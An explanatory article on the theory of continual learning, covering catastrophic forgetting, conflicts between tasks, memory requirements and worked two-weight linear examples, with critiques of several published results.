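# Theoretical limits on continual learning without forgetting

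## What does it mean to learn continually without forgetting?

Continual learning is learning from a stream of data whose character changes over time, without losing earlier knowledge. People do this routinely. Someone who takes up the violin, for example, does not forget how to play the piano. Artificial neural networks do it badly. A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the errors on a set of examples become small. When the examples change, ordinary training changes the same weights again and does nothing to preserve what they encoded before. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting, and it is often sudden and nearly complete.

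*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how practitioners in industry deal with forgetting by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the resources this takes. Most research on the problem looks for methods that need fewer resources. A smaller body of theory concerns what no method could achieve, and such claims need precisely defined terms.

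### The terms

A task is a distribution of inputs and their correct outputs that the learner meets during one stage of learning. A standard practice problem splits a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks, so that the network learns to tell zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and so on. Real data seldom arrive in such clean blocks, and van de Ven and colleagues discuss a "task-free" version in which the mixture of tasks drifts gradually. Clear boundaries make proofs easier, and much of the theory assumes them.

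The learner state is everything the learner carries from one task to the next: its weights, plus any stored examples, summaries or copies of older weights. Counting only the weights makes methods that store a lot of old data look more memory-efficient than they are.

Forgetting has a usual formula. Write A(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after the learner has trained on tasks 1 to i. After T tasks, the forgetting of task j is

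A(j, j) − A(T, j),

the accuracy just after learning the task minus the accuracy at the end. A network that scored 95% on task 1 when it finished training on it, and scores 60% after task 5, has forgotten 35 percentage points. Averaging over all the earlier tasks gives a single figure for the whole sequence. Theorists usually work with errors instead of accuracies, so that forgetting becomes the rise in error on an earlier task that later learning causes. The quantity can also come out negative, when later learning improves an earlier skill. Specialists call such improvement positive backward transfer, and it is hard to achieve.

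A low forgetting score does not make a good learner, since a network that never changes forgets nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues describe two extreme models, each tested on two tasks. One ends with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second, while the other, which is completely rigid, ends with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. They have the same average accuracy but opposite faults. The rigid model has stability, the ability to keep performing well on earlier tasks, but lacks plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks.

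A continual learner is usually judged against joint training, where a model trains on the data from all the tasks together. If a network learns two tasks when their examples are mixed but forgets one when it trains on them one after the other, it evidently has enough capacity for both.

### How the problem came to light

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named catastrophic interference in 1989, while studying neural networks as models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports the results of their best-known experiment. They trained an ordinary network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums. Within one to five trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the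 network got none of the ones right.

The two lists do not contradict each other, and they even share two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. So conflicting answers do not explain why the network forgot the ones, which is a large part of why the result was so troubling.

The loss was "catastrophic" by comparison with forgetting in people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers forgot the old pairs, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen ran a close analogue of that experiment on a network and again found a collapse, and Roger Ratcliff reported the same in 1990 for networks of several types and sizes. Specialists had known that new learning would disturb old learning to some extent. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and co-workers had speculated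 in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, but they do not.

Some of what a network appears to forget may be quick to relearn. The early experiments counted a pattern as forgotten if any output strayed too far from its learned value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network that had apparently lost everything could often recover it very quickly. French notes that later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting can be reversed this easily. The formula above records only accuracy after later training, so it does not distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that a little practice would restore.

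The effect may not be confined to machines. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The return to 40 was no faster than the switch to 8 had been, and French offers as one reasonable interpretation that learning the 8-second interval had erased the original learning. Rats that had learned both intervals concurrently could later switch between them rapidly. Networks show the same contrast between sequential and concurrent learning.

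*Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) calls the tension between keeping old learning and acquiring new learning the stability-plasticity dilemma, and asks how a system can achieve "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". For example, the mapping that guides an adult's hand towards a seen object appears fixed for life, but it adapts rapidly when the person puts on prisms that invert the visual field. Something must prevent a memory that can change this quickly from changing in response to every passing fluctuation, so Grossberg's concern is partly about which signals ought to alter memory at all. The later theory of continual learning mostly sets that question aside and assumes that every task counts, so the difficulty is to satisfy all of them.

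Grossberg's own answer to the dilemma is adaptive resonance theory, a family of models in which an input that matches an existing category refines it, and an input too novel to match any category starts a new one. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) claims that his theory solves the dilemma. However, a system that keeps adding categories needs more memory to store them, a requirement that is not part of the dilemma itself.

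### A model with two weights

French pictures learning as movement through a space in which each point is one complete setting of the network's weights. Training on old patterns brings the network to one point, and training on new patterns moves it to another, which may be useless for the old ones. The picture is more informative if each task corresponds to a region instead of a point, since a task usually has many good settings. This region, the task's solution set, contains all settings that solve the task well enough. A setting that lies in the solution sets of all the tasks is a shared solution.

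The smallest useful example has two weights, w₁ and w₂. The model takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Task A requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0), which fixes w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ free. With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical, the solutions to task A form a vertical line. The model is overparameterised for this task, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than the task constrains. Moving vertically doesn't change the model's output on task A, and the set of directions that leave the output unchanged is called the null space of the task.

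Task B requires the output 3 for the input (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ = 3. Its solutions form a sloping line that crosses the first line only at (1, 2), so that is the only solution the two tasks share.

Suppose the model starts at (0, 0) and trains on task A, then on task B. Ordinary gradient training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Training on task A therefore changes only w₁, and the model reaches (1, 0) with no error. On task B both inputs equal 1, so both weights rise by the same amount until their sum is 3, and the model stops at (2, 1). It now solves task B but has forgotten task A, where it outputs 2 instead of 1. If it had changed only w₂ while training on task B, it would have reached (1, 2), which solves both tasks.

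| Task | Input | Required output | Solution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | w₁ + w₂ = 3 |
| C | (1, 0) | 3 | w₁ = 3 |
| D | (0, 1) | 5 | w₂ = 5 |

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) formalizes this picture. Its ideal learner keeps the entire solution set of task 1, finds all the settings within it that do best on task 2, keeps those, and continues in the same way. In the example, it would keep the whole line w₁ = 1 and then narrow it to the point (1, 2). Peng and colleagues prove that if a shared solution exists, this learner ends with exactly the set of shared solutions, and so never forgets. The proof is simple because the learner searches only settings that already solve the earlier tasks. The result depends almost entirely on assuming that a shared solution exists and that the learner can compute and store entire solution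 sets. Linear models can meet the second requirement by storing one solution and a list of the directions still free, which never gets longer. Nobody knows how to meet it for deep networks, which is why Peng and colleagues call the learner ideal.

Assuming a shared solution also justifies using joint training as a yardstick. A shared solution minimizes every task's error, so it also minimizes any weighted sum of the errors. Joint training on A and B has its optimum at (1, 2) whether A counts for half the total or a hundredth of it. Without a shared solution, the best compromise depends on how much each task counts.

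Tasks A and C have no shared solution. Task C requires the output 3 for the input (1, 0), so its line is w₁ = 3, which is parallel to task A's line. These tasks conflict because they require different outputs for the same input. Parallel lines can also arise from tasks that don't conflict. Suppose a task requires the output 4 for the input (2, 0), which means w₁ = 2. This line is also parallel to task A's, but the inputs differ, so a function could output 1 for task A's input and 4 for the other. The model can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With a constant term b added to the output, w₁ = 3 and b = −2 satisfy both tasks.

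Compatibility between each pair of tasks is not enough either. Task D requires the output 5 for the input (0, 1), so w₂ = 5. Its line crosses task A's line at (1, 5) and task B's line at (−2, 5), but no point lies on all three lines.

### Whether the learner knows which task it faces

Tasks A and C are incompatible only for a learner that must answer without knowing which task it faces. A learner that is told the task can use w₁ = 1 for one and w₁ = 3 for the other. Any theorem about unavoidable forgetting therefore depends on what the learner receives at test time, and van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the learner always knows the task. It could keep a separate network for each task and forget nothing, so the challenge is to improve on that wasteful arrangement by sharing what the tasks have in common. In domain-incremental learning, the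 kind of problem stays the same but the circumstances change, as with driving in different weather, and the learner isn't told which circumstances apply. In class-incremental learning, the learner must choose among all the classes it has seen. If it studied pianos and guitars first, and saxophones and violins later, it must now tell all four apart, including pairs it never saw together. Working out which task an input belongs to is often the hardest part.

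Knowing which task an input belongs to does not prevent forgetting when the tasks share most of the network. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five categories and then on five others, with a separate output layer for each task on top of a shared body. The networks still forgot the first task. Resetting the upper layers of the shared body to their values from before the second task raised accuracy on the first task significantly, while resetting the same number of lower layers helped much less. This suggests that the forgetting came mostly from changes to shared weights near the output.

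Practical methods fall into three broad families. Regularisation methods add a penalty for changing weights that seem important to earlier tasks. Replay methods store or regenerate old examples and mix them into the new training data. Expansion methods add new parameters for new tasks, or reserve separate parts of the network for them.

### Different ways to fail

Each family addresses some obstacles but not others, because the obstacles differ in kind. The most basic is conflict between tasks. The solutions to A and C lie on parallel lines, which share no point, so a single predictor for both tasks must have error on at least one of them, regardless of how much storage it has or how clever the algorithm is.

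A learner can fail for lack of memory even when a shared solution exists. Suppose it starts task B knowing only that its current weights, (1, 0), solved the previous task. If that was task A, moving straight up is safe. But the previous task might equally have required the output 1 for the input (1, 1). Its solutions form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, which also passes through (1, 0) but is parallel to task B's line, so no weights solve both tasks. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart from its current weights alone. Establishing how much more it must store, and whether it needs a perfect record of the past, requires proof. Limited precision is part of the same problem, since a biological synapse or a cheap memory chip may store each weight only coarsely.

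Computation is also a limit. It is easy to check whether two lines on a plane cross, but Peng and colleagues note that deciding whether solution sets in many dimensions share a point is in general NP-hard, even when each set is a simple flat-sided shape. In practice, this means the running time of every known procedure grows explosively on the worst cases.

The path that training takes can also cause forgetting, even when the tasks do not conflict. They did not conflict for the model that stopped at (2, 1), and a simple hand calculation would have found (1, 2). Training missed that point because gradient training goes to a nearby solution of the current task, which in this case was the wrong one.

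Finally, a learner can preserve old skills so well that it cannot learn new ones. After tasks A and B, the two-weight model has only one acceptable setting left, so it can no longer learn task D, which would have been easy at the start, without getting worse at A or B. Larger networks have far more room, but they can also lose plasticity for reasons unrelated to protecting old skills. Van de Ven and colleagues cite 2023 work by Dohare and others in which ordinary training on a long sequence of tasks substantially reduced a network's ability to learn new ones.

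## When do the tasks themselves make forgetting unavoidable?

Tasks A and C require different outputs, 1 and 3, for the same input, so no single model can satisfy both unless it is told the task. The conflict floor is the lowest error that a single predictor can achieve across conflicting tasks.

### The cost of not knowing the task

The floor is easiest to calculate for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. The predictor gives each possible label a probability, and the loss is log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave the correct label. The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If q is one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if q is 1, the loss is 0.

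Suppose the labels for a particular input occur with probabilities π. A predictor that uses probabilities q has an average logarithmic loss of H(π) + KL(π‖q). The entropy H(π) measures how unpredictable the label is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖q) is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero when q = π and positive otherwise. Entropy is therefore the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) connects this interpretation of entropy with the importance of logarithmic loss in information theory.

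Now write T for the task, X for the input and Y for the label, and compare two predictors. One knows the task and uses that task's own label probabilities, π_T. Its average loss is H(Y|X,T), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input and the task are known. The other sees only the input. Its best prediction is a mixture, π̄, in which each task's probabilities count in proportion to how likely that task is given the input, and its average loss is H(Y|X). The difference between the two is the conflict floor:

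H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,T) = I(T;Y|X).

The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is how much information the task's identity adds about the label once the input is known. It equals the average of KL(π_T‖π̄), so it is zero only if all the tasks that could have produced an input assign it the same label probabilities.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives the floor in this form and sums it over the tasks, which multiplies it by their number. The work is a July 2026 single-author preprint, but the proof is only a few lines long, so readers can check it themselves. The result holds for any predictor, whatever its architecture, memory or training. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, reach the same quantity from outside continual learning.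 They study models that should perform any task on request, and ask how much error an incomplete task description causes. Their example is a request to predict whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital that doesn't specify a time limit. A patient who returns on day 20 counts as a "yes" if the limit is 30 days and a "no" if it is 7, so even an ideal predictor must sometimes be wrong.

Suppose two equally likely tasks have the same distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no label. They give opposite labels on a fraction p of the inputs and the same labels on the rest. Where the tasks agree, a single predictor can be certain and have zero loss. Where they disagree, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. The minimum average loss is therefore p bits per example. If p is 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 bits, and no single predictor can be right more than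 90% of the time across the two tasks, because it is wrong half the time on the conflicting inputs.

If every input carried a mark that showed its task, the floor would disappear, even with p = 1. An unreliable clue lowers it partway. For example, if the predictor can tell the task with 90% confidence, each conflicting input adds about 0.47 bits of loss instead of 1. Without any clue, the full floor remains. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (Javidnia, 2026) lists this case among the obstructions that no continual learner can overcome, because if two situations produce identically distributed inputs, nothing the learner observes can reliably separate them.

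The size of the floor also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between tasks. If they merged the two tasks in the example, the contradictory labels would count as noise within a single task. The floor would then be zero, although the best predictor would still lose p bits per example. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out that impossibility results take the division into tasks as given, while a stream of data has no division of its own. In their experiments, a small network learned to imitate another network whose weights drifted gradually, and dividing the same drift into finer tasks changed which parts of it the learner retained.

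### Forgetting the old answer or failing to learn the new one

The conflict floor limits total error, which is not quite the same as forgetting. Take half the squared error as the loss. A model that trains on task A and then fully on task C ends with the output 3, so its loss is 2 on A and 0 on C. A model that keeps the output 1 after training on A has a loss of 0 on A and 2 on C. The best compromise is the output 2, which has a loss of ½ on each task, so the floor for the pair is 1, half the total loss of either of the other models.

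Störk measured the same trade-off in a larger linear model. When the tasks conflicted, ordinary training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. Protecting the old task kept its loss at practically zero but left a loss of 13.94 on the new one. Störk describes this as moving a loss that cannot be removed, which is fair for these two strategies. But the total loss isn't fixed. When he varied the overlap between tasks, the best compromise had exactly half the total loss of either strategy.

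He also claims that the floor is a lower bound on the average forgetting of any single predictor. This can't be right under the usual definition of forgetting, because a model that never learns task C forgets nothing. His own protected model is a counterexample. The claim holds under the definition in *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026), where forgetting is the gap between a task's current loss and the lowest loss achievable on it, even if the learner never reached that loss. When tasks conflict, a learner must either get worse at the old task or fall short on the new one, so forgetting in the usual sense is unavoidable only if the learner has to master each new task.

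Replay does not reduce this part of the error. Even a learner that rehearses all its old data ends at the same compromise as joint training, where each task keeps its share of the error floor. In Störk's linear experiments, the floor fell only when he replaced shared feature directions with separate ones, and it reached zero when the tasks shared none. But a model can use separate directions only if something in its input distinguishes the tasks.

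### Forgetting as a change in outputs

Most forgetting does not come from conflict between tasks, so a theory also needs to describe the harm an update does when the tasks are compatible. Störk starts with a model whose features are fixed. A feature is a quantity that the model computes from the input, and the output is a weighted sum of the features. This describes the common practice of freezing a large pretrained network and training only a final layer on top.

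Let Δ be the change in the weights that results from learning task B. For an input with features φ, the output changes by Δ·φ. If the model had solved task A perfectly, this change is the whole of its new error, so the average of half the squared error is

forgetting of A = ½ ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the second moment of A's features: a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average, over A's inputs, of feature i times feature j. In the two-weight model, training on B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so Δ = (1, 1). Task A has only the input (1, 0), so Σ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives ½. Direct calculation agrees, since the model outputs 2 on task A instead of 1.

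Because ΔᵀΣΔ is an average of squares, it is zero only if Δ·φ is zero for essentially every input of task A. An update is therefore harmless to A exactly when it lies in A's null space. The move from (1, 0) to (1, 2) lies in that null space and solves B completely. Störk writes in his conclusion that forgetting is removable if and only if the two tasks' inputs occupy perpendicular sets of feature directions. This condition is too strict in general, because the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not perpendicular, yet tasks A and B have a shared solution. His formal corollary gives the correct condition, that some solution to B can be reached from A's solution by moving only within A's null space.

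The formula rests on three conditions: the features stay fixed, some setting of the weights solves task A, and training on A has reached it. The first can go if the calculation concerns the model's outputs instead of its weights. Let Δf be the change in output on one of A's inputs, and r the error that the model made there before it learned B. Expanding the square gives

change in A's loss = average of (Δf · r) + ½ average of (Δf)².

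This holds for any architecture and any training procedure. If task A was fully learned, r is zero and only the second term remains, so learning B causes no forgetting of A exactly when the outputs on A's inputs do not change. Changes to the weights, or to the outputs on other inputs, do not by themselves cause forgetting of A.

The condition that A was fully learned matters more. Suppose the correct output is 1, the model gives 0.8 after training on A, and learning B moves it to 1.1. The first term is −0.06 and the second is 0.045, so A's loss falls by 0.015. Later learning can't improve A this way when r is zero, because A's loss has no room to fall. Because of the same term, what looks like forgetting can be beneficial. In one of Störk's simulations, a model had memorized noisy labels, and further learning raised its loss on the old training data by 1.99 while lowering its loss on the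 data it would be used on by 3.37.

The argument also works with cross-entropy, where the forgetting of a fully learned task is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions on that task's inputs.

Störk's experiments confirm these identities to within rounding error, which checks the code more than the theory, since the identities are algebra. His tests of the fixed-feature formula on networks whose features change are more informative. In the deeper networks, the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Replacing Σ with the average curvature of A's loss along the line from the old weights to the new ones brought the correlation back to 1.00, but that average can be computed only once the new weights are known, so it cannot be used to predict forgetting in advance.

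### Conflict, limits of the model and limits of training

Störk splits a learner's final error into three parts. The first is the conflict floor. The second is the additional error of the best model of the chosen type, and the third is whatever training adds beyond that. The two-weight model can show each of them, with half the squared error summed over the tasks:

| Tasks | Final weights | Total loss | Conflict | Model too simple | Training |
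|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 1) | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| A, then C | (3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and D, jointly | (0, 4) | 1½ | 0 | 1½ | 0 |

Tasks A, B and D have no shared solution in this model, and the best compromise misses each target by 1. But no input has two different answers, so the conflict floor is zero, and adding a constant to the model's output is enough to solve all three tasks. Tasks can therefore lack a shared solution because the model is too limited, in which case a richer model can solve them all.

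In real networks, error caused by conflict between tasks is harder to separate from other error. Störk trained a three-layer network jointly on two tasks that required conflicting curves. The lowest error theoretically possible was 0.50 and the network's error was 0.60, so about a sixth of its error came from something other than conflict. When the inputs of the two tasks barely overlapped, the theoretical minimum was 0.001 and the network's error was 0.009.

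He also trained two language models on text from four domains, one domain after another. Forgetting was 0.164 nats per token in the smaller model and 0.399 in the larger (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of one). The unavoidable forgetting cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about which domain a text comes from. A classifier recognized the domain almost perfectly, so the unavoidable forgetting was at most 0.0048 nats per token. By these figures, at least 97% of the forgetting in each model was avoidable in principle.

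The low floor is plausible. Identifying one of four domains takes at most 1.39 nats, and an ideal predictor that starts a passage without knowing the domain loses at most that much over the whole passage, because the words gradually reveal it. Over 300 tokens this is less than 0.005 per token. But "avoidable in principle" means avoidable by an ideal predictor, and by a second measure of forgetting, joint training on all four domains would have removed only about 40% of it in the smaller model and 60% in the larger. The four domains were also easy to tell apart. The floor could be much higher for text in which the same question acquires a new answer, such as the name of a country's prime minister, unless the question included a date.

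### Assuming that a shared solution exists

Most positive theorems about continual learning rule out conflict by assuming that the tasks share a solution. Peng and colleagues need this assumption for their learner that stores whole solution sets, and they present their version as generalizing the assumptions in Evron et al. (2022) and Peng and Risteski (2022). If the shared solution also solves every task perfectly, the conflict floor is zero. The floor can also be zero when no shared solution solves every task perfectly, as tasks A, B and D show.

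The assumption lets theorists attribute any failure to the learner's memory, computation or training, and study each separately. Peng and colleagues suggest that it might be relaxed to settings that are nearly optimal for every task, but they don't pursue the idea.

The assumption is more realistic for some streams than for others. Standard benchmarks mostly satisfy its requirement that tasks not conflict. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the usual scenarios all involve "virtual drift", where each stage brings new kinds of input. For example, learning to separate zeros from ones and then twos from threes never requires a new answer for an old image. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence about streams in which the correct answers change.

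Nair and colleagues regard the assumption as strong and rarely met in practice, and replace the goal of zero forgetting with Pareto optimality. A setting of the model's parameters is Pareto-optimal if no other setting does better on one task without doing worse on another. For tasks A and C, every output from 1 to 3 is Pareto-optimal. Their algorithm picks one by minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses, and for linear regression it provably reaches the same answer as joint training, whatever the order of the tasks. By default, each task's weight is proportional to its number of training examples. If task A had 300 examples and task C had 100, the chosen output would be 1.5, closer to A's answer only because A had more data. Someone who cared more about C would have to set the task weights differently, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose them.

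## Must a learner that never forgets keep a perfect record of the past?

Even when the tasks share a solution, a learner can miss it because it has kept too little information about earlier tasks. The two-weight model has this problem if it reaches task B knowing only that the weights (1, 0) solved the previous task. The best-known account of how much a learner must keep comes from Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*. They argue that a learner that never forgets must have perfect memory. (Their other claim, that it must also solve an intractable computational problem, is a separate argument.)

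The perfect memory theorem concerns which solutions remain possible, and a record of those can be far smaller than the data. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) cites the theorem and infers that a learner with optimal memory would have to save all the data it has seen, but the theorem does not imply this.

### What the learner has to remember

Knoblauch and colleagues describe a learner by two update rules. When a task arrives, one rule computes new weights from the old weights, the stored information and the new data. The other rule then updates the stored information. With θ for the weights, I for the stored information and P for the task's data,

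θ_t = A_θ(θ_{t−1}, I_{t−1}, P_t)

I_t = A_I(θ_t, I_{t−1}, P_t).

The variable *I* can contain anything. In replay methods it holds old examples, and in elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, it holds an estimate of how much each weight matters to earlier tasks. Together, θ and *I* make up the learner state.

Theorists can choose any yes-or-no criterion for whether a learner has retained a task, such as an average error of at most 0.1. The weights that meet the criterion form the task's solution set. A learner is optimal if, after every task in every possible sequence, its weights are in the solution sets of all tasks seen so far.

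The definition also requires the learner to react the same way to any two tasks with the same solution set. This allows Knoblauch and colleagues to drop the data from the analysis and treat each task as a solution set. Read literally, the requirement also rules out any learner that stores raw examples, because it would store different examples from two data sets with the same solution set. So perfect memory in their sense can't mean a complete archive of the data.

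A learner does not need to remember every difference between settings of the weights. Suppose the second input is 0 in every task the two-weight model could be given. Then w₂ never affects the output, and all the settings on a vertical line solve the same tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues call such a group an equivalence set. Formally, the equivalence set of θ is the intersection of all possible solution sets that contain θ. A learner has perfect memory if its state is enough to reconstruct at least one setting from each equivalence set that the tasks so far have not ruled out.

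In the simplest version of the result, their Corollary 2, every optimal learner has perfect memory if each equivalence set is the solution set of some possible task. Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusion if, for each equivalence set, some finite sequence of tasks can narrow the solutions down to that set. It also requires that every setting the learner can reconstruct from its state solves all the tasks so far, and that a setting the learner can no longer reconstruct can never be reconstructed later.

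The idea behind the proof is that any gap in the learner's knowledge might matter later. Suppose the learner cannot tell from its state whether a particular setting solves all the tasks so far. The next task could be one that only this setting and its equivalents solve. The learner would then need to know whether they also solve the earlier tasks, which it cannot determine.

Knoblauch and colleagues expect the conditions to hold widely. In linear regression, for example, every setting of the weights is the unique best fit to some data set. Each equivalence set therefore contains a single setting, and unless something restricts the possible tasks, the learner must remember exactly which settings remain.

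### What if the tasks contradict each other?

The regression example shows a flaw in the definition of optimality. One possible task has (1, 2) as its only solution, and another has (1, 5). No learner can solve both, but an optimal learner must succeed on every sequence, including those that contain both tasks. So no optimal learner exists, and the corollary is only vacuously true. Theorem 2 has the same problem, since a sequence that narrows the solutions down to one equivalence set can be followed by one that narrows them down to another.

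The result still fails when contradictory tasks are excluded. On any computer, the weights can take only finitely many values, so there are only finitely many solution sets. Some sequence therefore includes a task for each solution set. If an optimal learner exists, it ends that sequence with weights that solve all of these tasks, and therefore every task in the family. A learner could start with those weights, never change them and need no memory.

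The proof suggests a better definition of an optimal learner. In the step that links optimality to memory, Knoblauch and colleagues treat the learner as able to determine whether any shared solution is left. An optimal learner would then be one that finds a shared solution whenever one exists and recognises when none does. Such a learner can exist even if tasks may contradict each other, so under this definition the theorem is not vacuous.

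The proof also contains a smaller mistake. Knoblauch and colleagues assume that two settings are equivalent if one solves every task that the other solves, but the first may also solve tasks that the second does not. Suppose that the only possible tasks are task A, which every setting with w₁ = 1 solves, and a task that only (1, 2) solves. Then (1, 2) solves both tasks, while (1, 0) solves only task A. A learner that always uses (1, 2) never needs to know whether (1, 0) still works. The mistake does not matter in cases like the regression example, where every setting is the only solution to some task.

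### Counting the bits

Knoblauch and colleagues do not say how many bits perfect memory takes. Their weights can be real numbers, and a single real number with unlimited digits could encode the whole history. A counting argument can give a figure for the simplest case, but it is a reconstruction and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose the learner chooses among n candidate settings, and any subset of them could remain after the tasks so far. This would be true if, for example, each task could rule out any one candidate. There are 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one.

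Now suppose that two histories leave the learner in the same state, although candidate 5 survives one history and not the other. The next task is one that only candidate 5 solves. After one history the learner should choose candidate 5, and after the other it should recognise that no shared solution is left. But a learner in the same state that meets the same task does the same thing, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets therefore needs its own state, which takes n bits. (A learner that could also act at random would not escape this, because it must be right every time.)

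A learner with n candidates never needs more than n bits, since it can store one bit for each candidate and flip it when a task rules that candidate out. With 1,000 candidates, a perfect record takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whether the tasks contained a hundred examples or a billion.

For a neural network, n is extremely large. A model with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. A perfect record doesn't need a bit for each of them, because the training data are also a perfect record, from which a learner could in principle work out all the solution sets again. The assumption that any subset could survive fails here, since a limited number of examples can produce only a limited number of different subsets. The size of a perfect record therefore depends on how varied the solution sets can be.

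### The Ideal Continual Learner

The ideal learner that Peng and colleagues describe has perfect memory by construction, because it keeps entire solution sets. Let K₀ be the set of all settings and L_t the loss on task t. The learner repeats one step:

K_t = the settings in K_{t−1} with the lowest L_t.

We can prove by induction that this learner never forgets when the tasks share a solution. Suppose K_{t−1} contains exactly the settings that solve tasks 1 to t − 1. It then contains the shared solution, so the lowest loss on task t within K_{t−1} is the lowest that any setting can achieve. The settings in K_{t−1} that reach this loss are therefore exactly those that solve tasks 1 to t.

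When the tasks have no shared solution, the learner can become, in the words of Peng and colleagues, "obsessed with the past". After task A, it keeps the line w₁ = 1. Every setting on that line outputs 1 on task C, which requires 3, so all of them are equally bad at C. The learner therefore keeps the whole line and makes no progress on C. It could still detect the contradiction by comparing its loss on C with the zero loss that a fresh model would achieve.

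Peng and colleagues also argue that the learner must store the whole solution set or equivalent information, such as all the data and loss functions. Suppose a setting ŵ solves tasks 1 and 2. If the information the learner stored after task 1 doesn't show that ŵ solves task 1, the learner can't tell that ŵ solves both, even if it finds ŵ while learning task 2. It will either conclude that the tasks share no solution or forget task 1. Since ŵ could be any solution to task 1, the learner must store enough information to identify all of them.

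This argument has a gap. Peng and colleagues assume that a shared solution exists. So if ŵ is the only solution to task 2, the learner can infer that it also solves task 1, without remembering anything about task 1.

Adapting the counting argument fills most of the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and two histories leave different sets of 500. Each set must contain a candidate that the other lacks, say candidate 5 in one and candidate 8 in the other. If the next task has only these two solutions, the learner must choose candidate 5 after one history and candidate 8 after the other. A shared solution exists in both cases, so the two histories must leave the learner in different states. There are about 2⁹⁹⁴·⁷ sets of 500, so the learner needs at least 995 bits. If any such history and task could occur, then, the assumption that a shared solution exists saves at most 5 bits out of 1,000.

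### A perfect record of fixed size

In linear regression, solution sets are so regular that a perfect record has a fixed size. Put the inputs of all the examples so far in a table X, with one row per example and one column for each of the d weights, and the required outputs in a list y. The total squared error of the weights w is

wᵀ(XᵀX)w − 2wᵀ(Xᵀy) + yᵀy.

The data affect the error only through XᵀX, Xᵀy and yᵀy. The entry of XᵀX in row i and column j is the sum, over all the examples, of input i times input j. A learner can therefore add each new example's contribution and then discard the example. At any time it can solve (XᵀX)w = Xᵀy to get the weights that joint training on all the data would give.

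XᵀX is symmetric, so only d(d + 1)/2 of its d² entries need to be stored. Xᵀy adds another d. For d = 1,000, the total is 500,500 + 1,000 = 501,500 numbers, however many tasks arrive. Each stored example would take 1,001 numbers, so the summary is smaller than the raw data once there are 501 examples, and about 2,000 times smaller for a million examples.

The earlier tasks of the two-weight model show how the record works:

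| Tasks so far | XᵀX (by rows) | Xᵀy | yᵀy | Best weights | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | any with w₁ = 1 | 0 |
| A, B | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 10 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| A, B, D | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (4, 8) | 35 | (0, 4) | 1½ |

After tasks A and B, the learner finds the shared solution (1, 2), which ordinary training missed. After task D, it finds the same compromise as joint training. From the error of 1½, it can also tell that the three tasks have no shared solution in this model. To compute that error it must store one extra number, yᵀy, so a learner with 1,000 weights needs to store 501,501 numbers if it must also recognise contradictions.

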